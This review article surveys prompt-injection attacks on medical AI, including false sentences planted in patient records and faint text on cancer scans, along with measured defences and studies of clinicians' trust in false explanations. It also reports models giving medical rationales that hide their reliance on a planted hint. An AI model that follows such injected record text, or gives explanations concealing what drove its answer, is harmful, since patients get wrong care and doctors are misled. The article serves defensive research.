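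When ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took an answer from the hint, they usually gave a medical argument for it, and a doctor reading that argument would not have known that the answer came from the hint. Claude mentioned the hint far more often but was just as likely to follow it.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar deletion test with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Deleting a clinical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time. Wrong answers changed 40% of the time and right ones 21%, a difference the researchers attribute to models using shortcuts to reach the right answers. A simpler explanation is that models are more certain of their right answers, so a single deletion is less likely to change them. When an answer stays the same after a deletion, it is therefore hard to tell whether the rationale was unfaithful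 or the model was confident.

More capable models don't necessarily give more faithful explanations. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) altered concepts in MedQA questions and compared each concept's effect on the answer with the effect the explanation implied. GPT-3.5 got a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50, with a wide margin of error (0.18 to 0.77), and the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower.

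### Instructions hidden in a patient's file

A language model receives the hospital's instructions, the doctor's question and the patient's record as one stretch of text, with no firm boundary between them. An attacker can exploit this by adding text to the record, which is called prompt injection. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines it as input that the model interprets as instructions rather than data. A false statement that reads like an ordinary clinical note can also work, even if it contains no command. If the model also processes images, the attacker can write on a scan in letters too small or faint for a doctor to notice.

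A language model writes both its answer and its explanation from the text it is given, so prompt injection usually corrupts both. The patient gets a wrong finding with a convincing explanation, and the attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or any calculation.

Four studies have measured this in medical settings. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 attacks using images of 18 confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. The injected text was an instruction to describe the organ as healthy. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, tiny or faint letters worked about as well as large ones.

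*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) used 100 video clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a polyp.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated conversations in which the researchers altered patients' messages, sometimes adding invented guidelines. Three small models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations. The researchers then tested three leading models on the most dangerous scenario, thalidomide for a pregnant woman.

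*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one false sentence to each of 10,932 medical questions and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

| Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer images | Tumours missed, before → after | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 17% → 57%; Claude 3 Opus 35% → 70%; GPT-4o 22% → 89%; Reka Core 41% → 92% |
| Surgical video, injected text | Accuracy, before → after | Gemini 2.5 Pro 80% → 45%; Gemini 1.5 Pro 74% → 26%; o4-mini-high 65% → 21%; Qwen 2.5-VL 70% → 21% |
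| Thalidomide in pregnancy | Unsafe advice in five attempts | GPT-5 5; Gemini 2.5 Pro 5; Claude 4.5 Sonnet 4 |
| One false sentence | Right answers turned wrong | GPT-5.4 36%; Claude Sonnet 4.6 40%; Gemini 3.1 Pro 65% |

Zhou and colleagues found that the false sentence succeeded 69.5% of the time when it was worded as if it came from an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, but only 18.5% when it was worded as the patient's own belief. Longer reasoning didn't reliably lower the success rate, which fell slightly for GPT-5.4, from 39.6% to 36.1%, but rose for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from 37.5% to 54.0%.

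In the surgical study, the stated reasons went wrong along with the answer. On ten clips with visible bleeding, the models had to describe the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. A false caption saying there was no bleeding cut the accuracy of o4-mini-high's description of the flow from 73% to 37%, and the accuracy of its final verdict fell by the same amount. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues conclude that the attack disrupts how the model perceives the video and doesn't merely override the verdict. Written reasoning can't establish that, because the model could equally have reached "no bleeding" first and then generated descriptions to fit.

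The leading commercial models released since spring 2026 seem to have no published medical tests. Two results from general tests suggest progress, though neither concerns false clinical notes. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes a further improvement in the next version.

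An attack's success also depends on the setting and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Marking off the record and filtering it

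Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in which researchers added one false recommendation to real discharge summaries. One summary told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models accepted this.

Suppose a doctor asks a model to write home-care instructions from a discharge summary, and the model recommends cold milk, citing the hospital's discharge advice. A digital signature would reveal a sentence added after the doctor signed the summary, but not one that the doctor had copied from an older note.

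The simplest defence is to put markers, called delimiters, around the record and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. The hospital can also repeat the question after the record, or warn the model that the record may contain false instructions. Another option is to use filters that look for injected text, then remove it or block the whole record.

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) compared these defences on 591 MedQA questions. They used eight kinds of injected text, two that give the model commands and six that try to persuade it. They tested Qwen and Llama alone and in MDAgents, a system that can assign a case to a team of model copies with different clinical roles. The table shows the percentage of right answers that changed to the attacker's choice. The last row is the researchers' own defence.

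| Defence | Qwen alone | Qwen in MDAgents | Llama alone | Llama in MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 26.8 | 52.2 | 60.9 |
| Delimiters | 30.3 | 27.8 | 53.6 | 62.0 |
| Question repeated | 23.6 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 55.5 |
| Warning | 20.1 | 18.7 | 51.0 | 61.1 |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 18.3 | 18.7 | 27.5 | 36.3 |
| DataSentinel (filter) | 18.7 | 18.3 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| PromptArmor (filter) | 14.3 | 15.0 | 17.7 | 23.9 |
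| Meta-SecAlign (trained model) | – | – | 48.9 | 54.7 |
| Check against findings | 4.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

Delimiters didn't help because the sentence about milk gives the model no command. A model that treats the record purely as data will still take the milk as part of the patient's treatment plan.

Warnings helped Qwen but not Llama, and had a moderate effect in other tests. Zhou and colleagues found that a warning lowered the attack's success rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in three models. *Multi-model assurance analysis* planted invented details in clinical cases. A protective prompt cut the share of answers that elaborated on those details from 66% to 44% on average, and from 53% to 23% for GPT-4o.

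PromptArmor was the best filter in the table, but it flagged none of the false texts from *MedMisBench* or from *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of 9,697 cases that includes unsafe advice hidden in retrieved documents. PromptArmor looks for commands, so it would probably miss the milk sentence too. PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel block the whole record when they find something suspicious, so an attacker could use them to leave a patient without an answer.

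Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, barely reduced the attacks. It also lowered accuracy on clean records in MDAgents from 81% to 62%.

### Requiring a citation for every claim

A hospital can require the model to cite a passage in the record for every claim, and software can check that the passage exists. This catches findings the model invented. But the sentence about milk is in the discharge summary, so a claim that quotes it passes the check. The citation still helps the doctor somewhat, because it shows that the advice rests on a single sentence.

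A citation can also be real without being the reason for the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that learned the capital of Germany in training and then cites a document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the document played no part in the answer. Afolabi and colleagues tested models that had to quote the question word for word, and removing the quoted text still rarely changed the answer.

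Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared models trained this way with the model they started from, using non-medical questions, and found no measurable improvement in faithfulness. The training never rewarded the models for citing the passage they had used.

Evidence from outside the record can be a stronger defense against false advice. Zhou and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web, check its sources and cite them in its answer. On a set of very hard questions, the attack's success rate fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. With the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the attack still succeeded 40.7% of the time, so the defense also depends on how well the model weighs conflicting sources. For the milk advice, a search could find treatment guidelines that contradict the summary.

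### Asking a second model

A second model can review the first's answer, but it may have the same weakness. Clusmann and colleagues used a second copy of each model as a supervisor and told it to look for malicious content in the image. The supervisor didn't help with Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core.

Teams of models have the same problem. Llama was more vulnerable in MDAgents than alone. Most of the agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of the records without an attack, and in almost two thirds with injected text. Sakib and colleagues explain that every agent reads the same false text, so there is no majority of unaffected agents to outvote the rest.

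A model from another developer is a better choice, but its mistakes won't be fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Suppose each of two models misses 30% of false notes. If their errors were independent, only 9% of false notes would get past both, but if they missed exactly the same notes, 30% would. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that checking for contradictions can't reveal an error that models share and make consistently.

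Bolla and colleagues suggest requiring models to agree on their reasons as well as their answers. In their tests, pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. But when a single model answered the same question ten times, it shared only 3% to 14% of its cited concepts from one run to the next, so an alarm based on this measure would go off for nearly every patient.

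### Checking advice against the findings alone

For the second check, the choice of what to examine may matter more than the choice of model. Sakib and colleagues took cases in which a model had followed the injected text and asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported that text. It rejected the text in 84% to 89% of these cases.

Their defence builds on this result. A small model first sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and advice. If any judgement may have influenced the answer, a larger model checks every judgement against the findings and general medical knowledge. The system deletes any that fail and answers the question again. In the discharge summary, the endoscopy result is a finding and the statement about cold milk is a judgement. Nothing in the findings supports that statement,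 so the system would probably delete it.

Keeping judgements out of the evidence the checker sees is essential. When the researchers let the checker see the whole record, a false note citing an expert consensus succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%, because the checker could treat the note as evidence for its own claim.

The defence costs about $2 per 1,000 records, but it has several weaknesses. An attacker who could rewrite the text up to five times after seeing the system's answers still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. On *MPIB*, where models write free-text advice, the number of harmful answers from Qwen in MDAgents fell only from 154 to 82 out of 582. The defence also assumes the findings are true, so it can't catch a false blood result. The hospital has to check blood results against the laboratory's copy.

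The defence can also delete true advice. On the hardest questions, adding a correct note raised the accuracy of Qwen in MDAgents from 37% to 83%, but the defence lowered it to 52% because the checker couldn't confirm many of the notes. A hospital might lose a specialist's advice about a rare disease this way. The tests also used short exam questions and benchmark cases, whereas real records are long and spread over many notes.

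### Repeating the question with details changed

The hospital can also ask the same question several times with changes that shouldn't matter, such as different phrasing or a different home town, and check whether the answer stays the same. Bolla and colleagues had a model reword each exam question three times. Across the six models tested, the answer stayed the same for between 49% and 90% of the rewordings. Even the most stable, a medical model called MedGemma, changed its answer about one time in ten with no attacker involved, so this check would raise many false alarms.

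It would also miss the milk sentence. That sentence appears in every version of the summary, so the model can recommend milk every time and give the same false reason.

Deleting the suspicious sentence is more informative than changing irrelevant details. If the milk advice disappears from the answer when the sentence is deleted, the sentence was its source. A hospital could repeat this for each piece of advice in a record, using one extra query each time. The test doesn't show whether the advice is wrong, because a doctor's genuine advice would disappear too. An attacker can also defeat the test by planting the advice in both the discharge summary and a nursing note, so that deleting it from either one leaves the answer unchanged.

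## Clinicians as the last check

Many proposals for protecting clinical AI rely on a person to catch whatever the software misses. Imam's warning system, for example, has someone verify each alert. Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Diagnostics*, write that clinically plausible explanations help people correct a model's errors. Their experiments compared heatmaps of bone fractures with regions marked by a specialist, but didn't test whether doctors catch a false heatmap.

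To stop an attack, a doctor has to notice that something is wrong, judge correctly what the patient has, and act on that judgement instead of deferring to the software. Suppose a model reports pneumonia and the heatmap marks the patient's shoulder. The doctor has to look at the heatmap long enough to see the problem, work out whether the patient has pneumonia anyway, and write a report that reflects that conclusion. If doctors managed each step four times out of five, they would stop only about half of all attacks (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

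### What each attack demands of the reader

A doctor can often spot the false heatmap in a prediction-preserving attack, at least when the bright area is in the corner of the image, as in the CheXpert experiments. The doctor should then ignore the heatmap and read the scan rather than reject the finding.

Studying the heatmap doesn't help against an explanation-preserving attack, but studying the scan does. The disease looks the same to the doctor as before the attack, so a doctor who reads the scan independently can contradict the model's output. Patient records don't offer this protection, because a doctor who opens a record with a falsified creatinine value sees the same false number the model received.

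Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, sort attacks by what a human reader would accept. They point out that an explanation that fits a wrong diagnosis can make people more confident in it. An explanation can also be ambiguous enough to fit both the true and the false diagnosis, as when a bright patch at the base of the lung could indicate either pneumonia or a pleural effusion. A heatmap shows which area influenced the model's output but not why it did, so a doctor who sees the right area highlighted may wrongly conclude that the diagnosis is right too. This makes an attack that produces a wrong diagnosis with a plausible heatmap harder to catch than one that only makes the heatmap absurd.

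Vadillo and colleagues assume that a highly expert user will recognise any plainly wrong output, which would mean that only ambiguity could fool an expert. Experiments with experienced radiologists give reason to doubt this assumption.

### Studies of deliberately false explanations

Nobody seems to have tested how often clinicians notice that an attack has falsified a heatmap. The closest studies used other tasks or cruder falsifications.

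For *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) recruited 200 crowd workers and kept the 140 who had taken enough time and varied their answers. Each saw 25 film reviews that a model had labelled positive or negative, with the words that supported the label highlighted. For some reviews, the researchers tested the harder case of a wrong prediction with a fitting explanation by reversing the label and highlighting the words that supported the false one.

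The workers rated their agreement with each label from 1 to 5. Over 3,500 answers, the average was 3.74 for the honest labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but tiny, and workers still tended to agree with the reversed labels. The model was 87% accurate, so some honest labels were wrong and some reversed ones right, but correcting for this would widen the gap only to about 0.2 points. Judging whether a film review is positive takes no special knowledge, so a lack of knowledge was probably not the problem. Some workers may not have read the reviews, and clinicians in a busy clinic might also skip reading what they are supposed to check.

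Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which features a model for bail decisions should use or avoid, then built one that relied on race and gender, the two features the students most wanted excluded. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, and asked them whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

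| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions past jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 88% |

Each row represents only about ten students, but the differences are large. All three explanations matched the model's predictions at least 97% of the time, because other features can stand in for race and gender. The first and third explanations contained nothing suspicious. A doctor would be in the same position as the students who saw them if a risk model used insurance status but its explanation listed only medical reasons.

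Lakkaraju and Bastani then let six other students explore the explanation interactively, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. The group is too small to prove much, but the result suggests that readers who can question the system have a better chance of spotting a misleading explanation than those who see a fixed one.

Written explanations can persuade people even when they are false. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 people and 23,840 observations, in which the language model GPT-3 argued that true news headlines were false and that false ones were true. These deceptive explanations convinced people more than honest ones did.

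In the closest clinical study (*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*), He, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave eight doctors an AI system's genuine insulin dose recommendations for ten cases, but with false explanations. They made the explanations by shuffling the scores among the features, and experts checked that none of the results could pass for a rare but real case. The doctors didn't know the explanations were false. This resembles a prediction-preserving attack, since only the explanations were altered.

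In a larger set of 40 cases, the doctors' average dosing error had fallen from 1.14 units without AI to 0.89 with AI and genuine explanations. The false explanations reduced the system's benefit and sometimes reversed it, and doctors with one to three years of experience did worst. However, He and colleagues measured benefit by combining accuracy with confidence, so a doctor who sensibly became less confident because the reasons looked strange may have scored badly.

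### Studies of ordinary AI errors

More clinicians have taken part in studies where the AI was wrong but nobody had tampered with its explanation. These studies mostly measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (failing to act because the AI gave no prompt). An attacker relies on the first kind when adding a false tumour to the findings and on the second when hiding a real one.

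*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from models the researchers had deliberately biased, and about half the participants also saw heatmaps. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

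| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by only 2.3 points, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the heatmaps to be obviously wrong and had expected participants to notice.

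This is strong evidence against relying on doctors, because the heatmaps had not been manipulated and showed the fault, but still didn't help much. A competent attacker would make them more believable. But the study was online, and the participants were not radiologists, who may be more used to judging heatmaps. The accuracy figures also can't show whether participants overlooked the heatmaps, misunderstood them, or saw the problem and followed the AI anyway.

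Eye tracking gives some evidence about what clinicians notice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, had 19 intensive-care doctors treat a mannequin in a simulated ward. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and could revise them after seeing AI advice with four explanations. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations, against 704 when it was safe). The extra attention went almost entirely to the recommended dose. Each explanation drew 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference the study was too small to interpret.

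The doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe advice by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but from the safe advice by only 0.04. They seem to have noticed and mostly rejected the dangerous doses without much help from the explanations. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings didn't match how much they had looked at the explanations. A hospital therefore can't find out whether doctors check explanations just by asking the doctors.

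Experience helps doctors resist wrong AI advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of the gap reflects the help that correct suggestions gave, but even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A real system that has worked well for months would build trust in the same way, which would help an attacker.

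*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports two effects that would help an attacker: people defer to an algorithm more when its output is difficult to check, and explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor who records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. This is most useful against explanation-preserving attacks, because the doctor can notice that the diagnoses disagree even when the explanation shows no sign of manipulation.

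*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested this order with 94 radiographers and students. They read X-rays of arms and hands, then saw a heatmap, and finally the AI's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray showed an abnormality.

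Rainey and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so their results can't show whether the order of reading helped. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) also had 50 doctors decide before seeing AI advice, but it randomised whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman. The case for reading first is therefore reasonable but largely untested.

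The main drawback is that the AI can no longer shorten the reading. If reading unaided takes one minute longer per scan, a radiologist with 60 scans a day loses an hour. Recording the initial answer takes only seconds more. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends keeping a record of the initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often the AI led a clinician to change a right answer to a wrong one.

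Having doctors read a scan before they see the model's output still leaves one attack possible. Vadillo and colleagues describe an attack that makes the model agree with a doctor's mistaken diagnosis. An insider who saw the doctor's initial answer could use it to choose which scans to alter. The hospital can prevent this by running the model and locking its result before the doctor enters anything.

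### Showing how uncertain the model is

A system can show a probability beside its finding, or decline to answer when a scan is unlike those it can handle. Either option takes almost no reading time, although the doctor must read the declined scans unaided. Rainey and colleagues showed the AI's confidence as a percentage but had no comparison group without it, so its effect is unknown.

Showing doctors the model's uncertainty helps more against ordinary errors than against attacks. A blurred scan may produce a probability of 55%, which gives the doctor a reason to look again. An attacker can push the probability much further, as in the CheXpert example, where the probability of a collapsed lung fell to 2%. A doctor who saw that figure would think the model was nearly certain that the lung had not collapsed.

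### Sending some cases to a second reader

A hospital can't afford to have two doctors read every scan, so it has to choose which scans get a second reading. Alarms based on conflicting explanations produce too many false alerts, as calculated earlier. Disagreement between the doctor's initial reading and the AI's is a better trigger because it directly concerns the diagnosis.

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* gives figures for estimating the workload. On chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung condition, the AI was right 84.7% of the time and individual doctors 80.8%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on

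0.808 × 0.153 + 0.192 × 0.847 = 0.29,

or 29 of every 100 X-rays. At three minutes each, the second readings would take nearly an hour and a half, compared with five hours for reading all 100 again. Easier diagnoses would cause fewer disagreements, and so would errors that the doctor and the AI share.

The first doctor's answer shouldn't automatically override the AI's when they disagree. The AI was more accurate overall in these figures, so that rule would discard many correct answers when there is no attack. The second doctor should see neither the heatmap nor the earlier answers, because a false explanation that misled the first doctor could also mislead the second.

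Asking for a second reading only when the doctor and the model disagree won't catch an attack that matches the doctor's own mistake. The doctors in this study recognised 72.7% of the X-rays that showed ARDS. If an attacker made the model report all of those X-rays as clear, about 27% would pass without a second reading because the doctor had missed the disease too. The hospital could estimate how many errors get through by also sending the second reader a small random sample of cases where the doctor and the model agree. No trial seems to have tested either arrangement against manipulated explanations.

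### Training with planted false explanations

A hospital can also train doctors on archived cases in which some of the explanations are false. He and colleagues used shuffled explanations, which are a practical model for this training, but they measured the harm and didn't train anyone to avoid it. It is unknown whether such training makes doctors better at catching attacks.

The cases used to train doctors should include wrong diagnoses with plausible heatmaps, correct diagnoses with false heatmaps, and plenty of untouched cases so that doctors can't do well by rejecting everything. Absurd heatmaps alone would teach them to trust anything that looks sensible. For each case, the doctor can say whether anything looked wrong, what the patient has, and what should happen next. Unlike accuracy alone, these answers show which step failed. Junior doctors are a sensible group to start with, since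 *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) concludes that they gain most from correct AI alerts and may lose most from wrong ones.

The scenarios in the intensive-care simulation and the examinations in the radiography survey each took about five minutes. At that rate, 20 planted cases would take a doctor an hour and 40 minutes, plus the time for untouched cases. Even a doctor who caught all 20 could be missing up to 14% of such manipulations, at 95% confidence (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Pooling results across a department would give a more precise estimate without lengthening anyone's session.
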